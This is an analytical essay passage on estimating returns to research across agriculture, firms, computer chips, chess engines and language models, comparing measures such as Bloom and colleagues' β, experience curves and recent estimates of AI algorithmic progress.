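Cotton yields were growing nearly three times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, while yearly research, including crop protection, rose by only about 70%. So research productivity increased, which makes β negative. Taken literally, a negative β means that each improvement makes the next one easier, and that a finite amount of research would make yields infinite. The cruder estimate of 1.1 is at least possible, but it is too high if cumulative research grew faster than yearly research, as it almost certainly did. If cotton researchers had already done the equivalent of 40 years' work at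 the 1969 rate by 1969, total research more than doubled by 2009 while yields rose by about 75%, for a slope of about 0.7.

The firms' growth slowed, and the equation attributes all of the slowdown to the improvements they had already made. But companies tend to grow fastest when they are young, so following the same ones for three decades would show slowing growth even if research remained just as effective. The cruder estimate avoids this problem and is above one for all four company measures. However, it has the same weakness here as it does for cotton, because a young company's cumulative research grows faster than its yearly budget.

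Neither estimate is good evidence about efficiency, because a company can double its sales by hiring twice as many people or buying a competitor. Sales per worker may not reveal efficiency either. Bloom and colleagues point out that in standard economic models, a more productive firm expands until its sales per worker are no higher than other firms'. The company data are more useful for checking whether research productivity has fallen outside a few hand-picked technologies. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) found similar declines among firms in China and Germany.

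### Which measure of progress, and whose research?

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, objects that the decline in research productivity depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises efficiency by a fixed percentage. Research productivity for chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 on that definition, but rose 64,197-fold if an idea is instead something that adds a fixed number of transistors.

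The objection to the title is fair, and Bloom and colleagues concede that they are really asking whether exponential growth has become harder to achieve. But the objection doesn't affect r. Transistor counts rose by a factor of about 1.16 million while research effort rose by a factor of 18, and both versions of research productivity follow from those two numbers. With the same β of about 0.2, one version, A^(−β), falls 18-fold and the other, A^(1−β), rises 64,197-fold.

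The choice of A does change r. If engineers halve the width of every feature on a chip, four times as many transistors fit into the same area, so measuring progress by width gives half the r that counting transistors does. In medicine, no measure is an obvious choice, and it is uncertain even whether research productivity has risen or fallen. Guzey and colleagues calculate that it fell 1.9-fold if progress means percentage growth in life expectancy, but rose 1.2-fold if each further year of life takes exponentially more ideas than the last.

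The choice of which research to count matters just as much. For wheat, counting crop protection research nearly doubles r, from 0.15 to 0.27, and for cotton it changes the sign of β. Erdil and colleagues explain that a narrow total often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Research on corn seeds rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, but only 5.3-fold with crop protection included.

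An OECD essay on the debate uses an even broader total, all American agricultural research, which stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008. Over that period corn yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 to 150, so their yearly growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. With constant research, a growth rate that falls by a third as yields rise by half implies a β of 1, compared with 7.2 for seed research alone.

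Even that wouldn't quite show that yields double when cumulative research doubles, because the integrated equation includes a constant. Yields rise in proportion to cumulative research only if the research done before 1980 equaled about 67 years of research at the 1980 rate. If it equaled 30 years, cumulative research nearly doubled from 1980 to 2008 while yields rose by half, which gives a slope of about 0.6.

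The conclusion holds up better for chips. The blog Nintil recalculated research effort for the chipmaker TSMC and the industry's equipment suppliers, adjusting their spending for wages in one version and for consumer prices in another. In both versions, effort rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues' alternative estimates range from an 8-fold increase since 1971 to about a 350-fold increase for Intel and AMD alone. Even the 350-fold increase gives an r of about 2.6.

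Timing is another problem. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, criticize Bloom and colleagues for comparing each year's growth with the same year's researchers, even though research adds to a stock of knowledge that pays off over many years and can lose its value. A fixed delay makes no difference if research grows at a steady rate, because research ten years ago was growing at that rate too. But if research growth has recently sped up, the results of the extra research are still to come, and the calculation overestimates β. The loss of value is a more lasting problem, because some research only makes up for that loss, for instance when pests adapt to a resistant crop.

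### Were the extra researchers doing the same work?

β may also be too high if the added research was less useful for reasons that have nothing to do with ideas running out. Bloom and colleagues mention one such reason themselves, which is that established companies may have shifted toward "defensive" research that protects their market position. They also suggest that cuts in basic research could have made other research less productive.

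In their figures for the whole economy, TFP roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell 41-fold. If the true β were 1, research productivity would have fallen only threefold. Defensive research could explain the difference only if the share of research aimed at real progress had shrunk to about a fourteenth of what it was. A smaller shift is plausible, but it would leave r well below one.

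Another possibility is that the average researcher has become less able. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) models people as choosing between research and other work according to their abilities. The people best suited to research enter first, so average ability falls as the research workforce expands. Using earnings data, Ekerdt and Wu conclude that average ability has fallen substantially, and that this accounts for a substantial part of the decline in research productivity.

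Bloom and colleagues' wage adjustment is meant to deal with this, but it works only if pay closely follows ability. The average graduate has probably changed too, because a much larger share of people now go to college. When Bloom and colleagues assumed that pay for a graduate of the same ability had grown by an extra 1% a year, β for the whole economy fell from 3.1 to 2.5, which raises r from 0.32 to 0.4.

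The distinction matters for forecasts because researchers' average ability stops falling once research stops taking a growing share of the workforce, while the difficulty that β is supposed to measure increases with every improvement. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, future research should raise efficiency by more than the historical slope suggests.

### Ideas or growth?

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, asked separately whether research still produces as many patents and whether patents still go along with as much growth. To do this, they matched patents to Census Bureau records of nearly all private American employers from 1977 onward.

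Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose over the period. Within a given firm, the increase in patents that went with a 1% increase in research spending rose from 0.26% to 0.48%. Doubling research spending therefore went with about 20% more patents at the start of the period and about 39% more at the end. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker didn't weaken either. But the growth that remained after accounting for patents fell, particularly after 2002.

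These results also cast doubt on the company sample that Bloom and colleagues used. Patents per research dollar fell among publicly traded firms, but those firms' share of American patents also fell, from 63% to 55%. Manufacturers' share of "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, dropped from 73% to 12%.

Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since companies keep many inventions secret and may have started patenting smaller ones. Fort and colleagues get similar results when they count breakthroughs or citations from other firms, which makes it less likely that patent quality simply fell. They acknowledge that the ideas that matter most for growth could be ones that nobody patents.

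Even if Fort and colleagues are right, r for the whole economy is still about a third, because r measures how much efficiency rises, not how many ideas researchers have. Their results change the likely explanation for that value. If regulation or weaker competition held back growth, research could achieve more in a field without those obstacles. But they also suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, which would be a real decline in the returns to research even though each firm's own patents are as useful to it as before.

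They also object to β itself. Bloom and colleagues calculate it from the gap between research and growth, so a separate β for every industry and period lets the equation match any data. Calculating β this way doesn't test whether past improvements are what made further progress harder.

Erdil and colleagues tried to test the equation more directly by checking whether including research effort improves its fit to the data. In many practical cases, no measure of effort fit significantly better than setting λ to zero, which would mean research has no effect on progress. That is hard to believe. A more likely explanation for the result is that research and efficiency both follow smooth trends, as output and cost do. The chip data therefore give a fairly reliable ratio between two growth rates, but they can't show how much faster chips would have improved if companies had doubled their research.

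## Why do some technologies improve so much faster than others?

The number of transistors on a processor grew by about 35% a year between 1971 and 2014, doubling every two years. That is about 23 times the growth rate of productivity in the whole US economy, which has been about 1.5% a year since the 1930s. Yearly progress equals the slope multiplied by the growth of the research input, so chips could have improved faster because of a steeper slope, faster-growing research, or both. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, chip research grew by 6.8% a year and research in the whole economy by 4.3%. Faster-growing research therefore accounts for a factor of 1.6, and the steeper slope accounts for the remaining factor of about 15.

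Bloom and colleagues suspect that chip research grew so quickly because so many industries use chips. Demand for better chips rose fast enough to justify hiring more researchers, even as each researcher added a smaller percentage improvement.

### Two slopes for the same chips

Chips also show how much a slope depends on the choice of input. Chip research grows 6.8% a year, so it doubles in about ten years. The table shows what else changes in that time, using continuous growth rates. The rates for cost and output come from Lafond and colleagues, whose 38 years of data may not match the research data exactly.

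| Quantity | Yearly rate | Change while research doubles once |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort | +6.8% | 1 doubling |
| Transistors per processor | +35% | 5.1 doublings |
| Cost of a transistor | −50% | 7.3 halvings |
| Cumulative number of transistors made | +58% | 8.6 doublings |

The cost of a transistor halves 7.3 times when cumulative output doubles 8.6 times, so w is 0.85. It halves 7.3 times when research doubles once.

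Confusing the two slopes gives absurd results. If an r of 5 were an experience exponent, cost would fall by 97% with each doubling of output. In an online discussion of a possible "industrial explosion", in which robots build ever more robots, one participant wrote that computer chips need only 0.2 doublings of production to halve in cost. That figure is probably the β of 0.2 for chips, which refers to research. In the transistor data, cumulative output doubled 31 times. At five halvings per doubling, cost would have halved 155 times, but it halved about 27 times.

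Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which models how quickly AI might advance, estimates returns to research for computer hardware. It measures progress by how much computation a dollar buys, and research by cumulative spending, adjusted for inflation.

| Period | r | Yearly growth of computation per dollar | Yearly growth of cumulative research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
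| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| Whole period, 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| Graphics processors only, 2006–2022 | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

Davidson uses 5.2 as a central estimate because most AI runs on graphics processors. But he calls the numbers in this part of his report, including forecasts of investment, "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Forethought, which studies advanced AI, cites his estimates and warns that they may be somewhat too high.

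The warning is well founded, because Davidson assumes for simplicity that research caused every gain in computation per dollar, although chipmakers were also building larger factories and gaining practice. In the two-input formula, r includes w₁ × g/h, the effect of output multiplied by the ratio of the two growth rates. For chips that ratio is about 7, so even a weak effect of experience adds a lot to r. If experience had an exponent of 0.22, as in the wartime labor data, it would account for about 1.5 of the 7.1.

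Research outside the chip industry could inflate r too. Bloom and colleagues note that a discovery in another branch of materials science may improve chips without the research appearing in chip firms' budgets. But Davidson measures research in dollars, which probably lowers r. Graduates' pay has risen faster than prices, so research spending has grown faster than the number of researchers it can pay for.

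None of these corrections looks large enough to bring r below one by itself. Because output and research both grew steadily, the trends alone can't rule out that experience caused nearly all the improvement, but that would mean chip research achieved almost nothing.

### Transistors, speed or usefulness

The steep slope also depends on counting transistors, which are only a means to faster or cheaper computing. For a few decades this hardly mattered. According to the National Academies' *Computer and Semiconductor Technology Trends and Implications*, the performance of a single processor core doubled about every two years until the early 2000s. Then faster clock speeds began to produce more heat than chips could withstand, so manufacturers put several cores on each chip instead. The transistor count kept doubling, so r by that measure stayed near 5, but r for the speed of one core fell. A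 program that couldn't divide its work among several cores gained much less from the extra transistors.

Price-based measures also disagree with one another. AI Impacts, a research group, reproduces data from Muehlhauser and Rieber on how many instructions per second a dollar buys. The number rose about tenfold every five years from 1940 to 2014, and about tenfold every four years after 2000. The later pace is a continuous rate of about 58% a year, more than twice what Davidson found for 2008 to 2018. If research grew by 6.8% a year, that pace implies an r of about 8.5.

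Usefulness is harder to measure, but we can calculate r under different assumptions about it. If doubling the transistors on a chip makes it 41% more useful, r falls from 5 to 2.5, which happens to match the estimate based on the chip industry's total factor productivity. For r to fall below one, doubling the transistors would have to make a chip less than 15% more useful. That may well be true for someone writing letters, but not for a customer who buys computation in bulk and needs twice as much of it.

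Experience curves also depend on the choice of unit, so the w of 0.85 is less solid than its small standard error suggests. The total number of transistors made equals the number of chips times the transistors on each. If transistors per chip grew by 35% a year, about 23 percentage points of the 58% growth in output came from making more chips. Measured against the cumulative number of chips, the exponent for the cost of a transistor would be about 2.1. This figure is rough, because the 35% refers to processors while the output data cover transistors in general. But it shows that whether efficiency more or less than doubles with each doubling of experience can depend on whether experience is counted in chips or transistors.

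### Improvement as a random search

Choosing different units can change how steep a slope is, but it doesn't explain why progress follows a power law. John Muth offered one explanation by modeling improvement as a random search, as McNerney, Farmer and colleagues describe in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009). In his model, a firm keeps trying new methods at random and adopts any that cost less than the current one.

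Suppose a new method is equally likely to cost anything between $0 and $1. If the current method costs 50 cents, half of all attempts will beat it, but if it costs 10 cents, only one in ten will. A successful attempt halves the cost on average, whatever the current cost. Successes therefore become rarer, but their average percentage reduction stays the same. After t attempts, the average cost is 1/(1 + t) dollars, which is 50 cents after one attempt, 10 cents after nine and 1 cent after 99. In the long run, cost halves each time the number of attempts doubles.

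That slope of one depends on how common good methods are. In the general version, the chance of beating a low cost c is proportional to c^γ, and the slope is 1/γ. With γ = 3, halving the cost to beat makes success eight times rarer, so doubling the number of attempts lowers cost by only about 21%.

This closely matches the equation that Bloom and colleagues use for research. Efficiency, A, is 1/c, so the chance of success is proportional to A^(−γ), just as research productivity is proportional to A^(−β) in their equation. In Muth's model, research productivity falls because better methods are harder to beat, even if researchers are as able as ever and never run out of things to try.

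The exponent relates cost to the number of attempts, not directly to output or research. McNerney and colleagues assume one attempt per unit of output, which makes the exponent a w. If attempts instead grow in proportion to researcher-years, the exponent is an r. For chips, only one of these assumptions can be right, because output and research grew at very different rates.

Muth's model also doesn't easily explain a slope as steep as 5. That would require a γ of 0.2, which means about 40% of random attempts would cost less than a hundredth as much as the most expensive method. It is hard to believe that good chip designs were ever that common.

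Forethought offers a different explanation for the power law, one that more easily allows steep slopes. A field may contain many separate problems that vary enormously in difficulty. For example, it might have ten problems that take between one and two researcher-years each, ten that take between two and four, ten that take between four and eight, and so on. Researchers solve the easiest first, so each doubling of total effort lets them finish roughly ten more. If every solution raises efficiency by 7%, ten of them double it, and r is 1. A field with fifty such problems at each level of difficulty would have an r of 5. On this account, chips improved so much because their designers had unusually many separate improvements to make, each multiplying the benefit of the others.

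### Parts that must change together

McNerney and colleagues extended Muth's model to products with many parts. In their version, an engineer picks a part at random and draws new costs for it and every part that depends on it. The engineer keeps the changes only if the group's total cost falls.

Suppose a machine has two parts that each cost 10 cents, and redesigning a part gives it a random new cost between $0 and $1, with every cost equally likely. If the engineer can change either part alone, one attempt in ten lowers its cost. If changing one part forces a redesign of the other, the two new costs must add up to less than 20 cents, which happens one time in 50. Once each part costs 5 cents, the chances fall to one in 20 for a separate part and one in 200 for a linked pair. Halving the cost therefore makes success half as likely when the parts are separate and a quarter as likely when they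 are linked.

If d parts must change together, the exponent is 1/(γ × d). The table takes γ as 1.

| Parts that change together (d) | Chance of success after cost halves, relative to before | Exponent | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 29% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.33 | 21% |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.20 | 13% |

If each change involves three linked parts, the model gives roughly the 20% learning rate of the early airplane factories. The total number of parts doesn't affect the long-run slope. A product with a thousand parts takes longer to settle into its power law than one with ten, but then improves just as steeply if each change involves the same number of parts.

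In real designs, some parts are harder to improve than others, and the hardest one eventually limits how fast the total cost falls. In one simulated design, the most constrained part could improve only through changes that involved four parts, while every other part could improve through easier changes. That part came to make up most of the cost, so the total cost stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply whenever an attempt to improve the part succeeded. In another design, four parts were equally hard to improve, so their setbacks and successes averaged out and the total cost fell steadily.

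McNerney and colleagues checked their formula against simulations, which is much easier than checking it against real products. They point out that d depends on how finely an engineer divides a design, since a car's electrical system can count as one component or as hundreds. Nobody can observe γ directly. Someone who had already seen the cost data could therefore choose values of d and γ that make the formula fit almost any slope. A proper test would have to fix both values before looking at the data.

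Engineering offers some independent support for the idea. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, try to explain why yearly improvement ranges from 3% to 65% across technologies. They draw on the engineer Daniel Whitney's comparison of chips, which process information, with machines that carry power. A chip designer can often change one block without disturbing the others. In a power system, the part that sends energy must match the part that receives it, so changing one usually requires changing the other. Designers of power systems also make single parts do several jobs to save weight, and have to deal with side effects such as heat and corrosion.

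Basnet and Magee add a second cause, which is how strongly performance responds to a change in size. Each halving of the width of a chip's features quadruples the number of transistors that fit in the same area, so repeating one kind of improvement keeps producing gains. Making equipment larger can help too. Bela Gold found that doubling the size of a blast furnace reduces its cost (presumably per unit of capacity) by about 40%. But engineers can't keep doubling the size of a furnace for decades, whereas chipmakers had room to halve the width of features many times.

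### Small units, custom projects and physical limits

Many people expect small, standardized products to improve faster than large, customized ones. Standardization has a clear advantage in Muth's model. Suppose a builder tries ten methods on each of ten houses. If the houses are identical, the builder can carry the best method forward, and after 100 attempts the average cost is about 1 cent on the dollar. If every house needs a different method, the search starts again each time, and the average cost stays at about 9 cents however many houses the builder finishes. This fits American housebuilding, and also the contrast between South Korea, which repeated its reactor designs, and other countries, where nuclear costs rose.

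A factory that makes a million panels has more chances to try something new than an industry that builds ten power stations. But if each unit allows ten times as many attempts, the model predicts that cost drops once, by about half with an exponent of 0.32, and then follows the same slope as before. Small units would therefore help mainly by letting output double more often, which speeds up yearly progress without steepening the slope.

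Lafond and colleagues' exponents don't show a clear advantage for small units either. Solar panels have a much higher exponent (0.38) than wind turbines (0.07), which fits the usual argument that small units improve faster. But laser diodes, which are tiny, have an exponent of only 0.27, while methanol and ammonia, which are made in large chemical plants, have exponents of 0.92 and 0.74. Size is therefore a poor guide to the slope, though it could still have an effect, since these products also differ in many other ways.

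The role of physical limits is clearer, because a power law can continue only while there is room to improve. Starting from the first coal plants, thermal efficiency could double only about four times before reaching the theoretical limit of typical designs, and engineers had achieved most of those doublings by the 1960s. By contrast, the number of transistors on a processor doubled about 20 times between 1971 and 2014.

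Chips also have physical limits. Doubling the number of transistors 20 times on the same chip area requires features about a thousand times narrower, and another thousandfold reduction would make them smaller than atoms. Once shrinking ends, chipmakers can still make progress by stacking circuits, designing chips for particular tasks or making larger chips. Davidson assumes that r for hardware will fall toward zero as physical limits approach. His estimates dropped from 7.1 before 2008 to 4.3 in the following decade. This may be an early sign of that fall, but ten years of data are too few to distinguish a lasting decline from a temporary slowdown.

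## What has been measured for software and AI?

Researchers have estimated r for several kinds of software, from chess programs to language models, and the best data come from chess. Most of the central values lie between 0.8 and 3.5, lower than the 5 for computer chips but much higher than the 0.32 for the US economy. Nearly all the ranges include 1, so we can't tell from them whether doubling research more than doubles efficiency or less than doubles it.

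### A chess engine

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers keep improving. A network of computers called Fishtest checks whether each proposed change makes the program stronger. This leaves an unusually complete record of both research and results. Erdil and colleagues used the data for 2013 to 2024.

They first converted playing strength into efficiency. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, and Stockfish's developers estimate how many Elo points each new version gains. An engine also plays better if it has more time to compute, and doubling its time is worth about 99 points. An improvement in the program is therefore equivalent to extra computing time:

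efficiency gain = e^(Elo gain / 143)

A version that is 10 points stronger plays as well as the old version would with 7% more time. To match a version that is 100 points stronger, the old version would need about twice the time. By this measure, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year.

For research effort, they used the number of tests that Fishtest completed each day, which grew by 23% a year. They fitted the research equation to 255 measurements of efficiency, allowing for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to judge positions. The fit gave a λ of 0.39, which means that doubling the number of daily tests speeds up progress by 31%, and a β of 0.48, which means that each doubling of efficiency slows progress by 28%. The ratio λ/β gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could plausibly be between about 0.5 and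 1.1.

Dividing 55% by 23% would have given an r of 2.4, nearly three times as high. But that would treat all of the progress as a result of growth in testing, and Stockfish would have improved even if the number of daily tests had stayed the same. If testing hadn't grown, this method would give an infinite r.

The slope of 0.83 applies when testing grows steadily. If the number of tests a day is constant, the same fit gives a slope of 1/β, or about 2.1. The 0.83 matters more for AI that does its own research, because research effort would grow along with efficiency.

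Including research effort also improves the fit to the Stockfish data by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.004), which wasn't true for US productivity (p = 0.13). When Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to the first four-fifths of the Stockfish data, the version with testing made the remaining fifth about 16 times as probable as a version without it. But volunteers may run more tests when a new idea looks promising, in which case the promising idea causes both the testing and the progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for an outside influence on testing that would let them correct for this, but didn't find one.

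### One growth rate per field

Few other programs have such a detailed record. Erdil and colleagues also studied four fields where earlier work gave only an average rate of improvement over several years. To measure research effort, they used OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, to count how many people had written papers on each subject.

A single growth rate can't determine both β and λ, so the researchers started from a very broad range of possible values for r, with a median of one and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37, and used the data to narrow it. The researchers' doubling times in the table are calculated from their published ratios.

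| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within set limits) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

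For the first two fields, the median is almost exactly the ratio of the two growth rates, so the statistical model adds little except a margin of error. The Stockfish example shows how misleading that ratio can be, and without a year-by-year record, nobody can check whether it is misleading here too.

Logic solvers, which look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions at once, have the highest r because so few researchers joined the field. They also have the only range that lies entirely above one. But Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time instead of measuring it directly. They relied on a study which concluded that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, and they assumed that hardware had doubled in efficiency every two years.

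The fields also measure different kinds of efficiency. Computer vision studies measure the computation needed to train a system, and reinforcement learning studies measure the amount of practice a system needs. For AI that does research, the more relevant measure is how much work a finished system can do with a given amount of computation, as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains. Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and colleagues did this work, puts more weight on Stockfish because its data are the best.

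### Estimates for language models

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the same method to language models, measuring research by the number of papers. Their central estimate was above one and higher than those for computer vision and reinforcement learning, but the range was again very wide.

They also tried a second measure, based on what one company put into its research. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's staff grew at a continuous rate of 85% a year and its spending on compute at 130%. They estimated that compute made up about two-thirds of research spending, and weighted the two growth rates accordingly. They put the growth in the training efficiency of language models at 110% a year, which is a tripling every year. Dividing efficiency growth by input growth gives

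r = 1.10 / (0.67 × 1.30 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This uses the same shortcut that went wrong for Stockfish. The shortcut is reliable only if efficiency and inputs have both been growing steadily. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for steady efficiency growth weak.

A third estimate comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), in which Tom Davidson and his coauthor Houlden estimate the r that would apply once AI systems did all AI research on a fixed stock of hardware. They count software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of an AI system. The table shows how they adjusted the computer vision estimate of 1.4 to get their median of 1.2.

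| Adjustment | Reason | r afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Reduce by a quarter | Compute for experiments would no longer grow | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers could no longer move on to ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
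| Subtract 0.5 | Improvements will be harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The 9/16 comes from two estimates for image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI found that it doubled every 16 when performance was held fixed. Davidson and Houlden use the slower rate to estimate progress without larger hardware, because researchers who keep getting bigger machines can look for the easy improvements at each new size.

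The upward adjustments nearly triple r and the downward ones then cut it by about 70%, so the result depends more on judgment than on the original measurement. For example, the factor of 2 is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine learning experiments, and about 2.5, from studies of human productivity. With 1.7, the final r would be almost exactly one. Forethought gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with about a 60% chance that it is above one, and calls the whole exercise speculative.

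### How fast has training efficiency risen?

An estimate of r for language models can be no better than the estimate of efficiency growth it uses. For several years, the standard figure came from a statistical analysis of hundreds of language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved every eight months, which amounts to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

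In their model, efficiency depends only on the date, as if every developer had equally good methods. Whitfill argues that this biases the result, because the AI models trained with the most compute also tend to use the best methods. Correcting for this bias could reduce the estimated total gain by about a factor of ten.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. The researchers took a small language model, removed one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a total of 21.7-fold over an older design, but the actual total was 7.9-fold.

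They then trained models of different sizes and found that switching from LSTMs to transformers became more valuable with scale. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, and transformers are the design behind today's language models. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. Extending this trend to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023 implies a 352-fold gain from the early transformers alone. Better rules for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text multiply the gain by 3.7, and the remaining improvements multiply it by 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the switch to transformers and the better division of compute, the two changes whose benefits depend on scale.

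This matters for r because some of the measured progress required no new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers had settled on a modern transformer and from then on only trained larger versions of it, efficiency would still have risen by 63% a year measured against LSTMs, but not at all measured against a standard transformer. An r based on the LSTM comparison would count gains from buying more chips as gains from research, although those gains also depended on someone inventing the transformer.

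These estimates assume that the trend for LSTMs holds up to about 100,000 times as much compute as the experiments used. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the values adjusted during training). More careful tuning might also have made the LSTMs more competitive at large sizes. But the two scale-dependent changes would account for most of the gain even if the difference in slope between transformers and LSTMs were 25% larger or smaller than measured.

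Training data may be the largest remaining source of progress, but Gundlach and colleagues didn't run experiments on it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Developers now filter their text heavily, pay experts to write examples, and train small models on the output of larger ones. DistilBERT, an early example of the last technique, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT with 3% of the training compute. The 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, so it understates the compute needed by anyone who doesn't already have a larger model.

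Estimates of software progress depend heavily on which improvements are counted. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and by early 2026 a program called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that this 600-fold saving might break down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms, and 2.5 from fitting the program to the hardware. These factors are guesses chosen to be consistent with the total. Excluding cheaper hardware leaves a 100-fold saving in seven years, or a little less than a doubling each year. Excluding better data as well leaves 12.5-fold.

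The same essay warns against counting some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, the share of their total capacity that it can use might fall from 60% to 40% until its engineers restore it to 60%. An engineer could call the recovery a 1.5-fold improvement in software, but an estimate of compute growth that assumes 60% use of the new chips already includes it.

Other recent estimates are much higher than the standard figure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median of these lines implies a 16-fold gain in efficiency each year, and a weighted average implies 60-fold. The paper comes from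 MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, which expects a gain of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

Each line goes through only a few models, so one unusual pair can produce an absurd rate. For example, Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve more than 200-million-fold in a year. Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier, because later developers can copy methods that work and train on the output of existing models. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves 10-fold each year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. This estimate includes improvements made after the main training.

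The next table divides each estimate of efficiency growth by the growth in OpenAI's research inputs that Ho and Whitfill used. The periods and developers don't match, so the last column shows only how sensitive r is to the choice of estimate.

| Estimate of training efficiency | Models covered | Gain each year | Doubling time | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 11 months | 0.6 |
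| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 0.9 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Recent models | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 3 months | 2.4 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 2 months | 3.6 |

### Whose research, and whose compute?

The research side of the ratio is also hard to measure, because ideas spill over from one field to another. A count of papers on language models leaves out researchers in other fields whose work improved those models. For instance, transformers use shortcuts between layers called residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision. A count of OpenAI's staff and compute similarly leaves out the university research that the company draws on.

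As with crop research, narrow and broad counts of research can grow at different rates. Universities have probably added staff and compute more slowly than AI companies have, so including them would lower the measured growth of research and raise the estimate of r. Deciding how much outside work to include takes judgment, because many academic ideas may not work at the scale of the largest models.

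Leaving out compute, by contrast, makes r look higher. AI researchers have had more computing power to test their ideas with each year, and an estimate that counts only authors attributes the resulting progress to them. In the OpenAI figures, dividing efficiency growth by staff growth alone gives an r of 1.3, while including compute gives 0.96. The estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning, logic solvers and linear programming all count only authors. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because faster machines let researchers explore more complex ideas.

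Forethought makes a fairly small correction for this, from 4 to 3, arguing that the most informative experiments are about as large as the training run of a leading model. Since those training runs have grown along with the available compute, researchers can't run many more such experiments, and the extra compute has mainly let them run more small ones. How well researchers could compensate if compute stopped growing is a separate question.

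The Stockfish estimate has a different problem. It measures research by the number of computer tests, so it already includes compute but not the hours people spend thinking of changes to test. The r of 0.83 is therefore closer to a return on experiments than a return on researchers.

### Experiments on returns

Because past data mix all these causes, Ho and Whitfill think researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further statistical analysis. They propose varying algorithms and training data separately to find out how much of the progress comes from data. They also propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. If those with small budgets found nearly as many improvements as those with large ones, growth in compute would explain less of past progress. A third proposal is to test whether methods that work in small models still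 work in large ones. This would be the hardest to carry out, since a full-scale test costs as much as training a leading model, which few organizations can afford.

In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a smaller study that directly measures the returns to research effort. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

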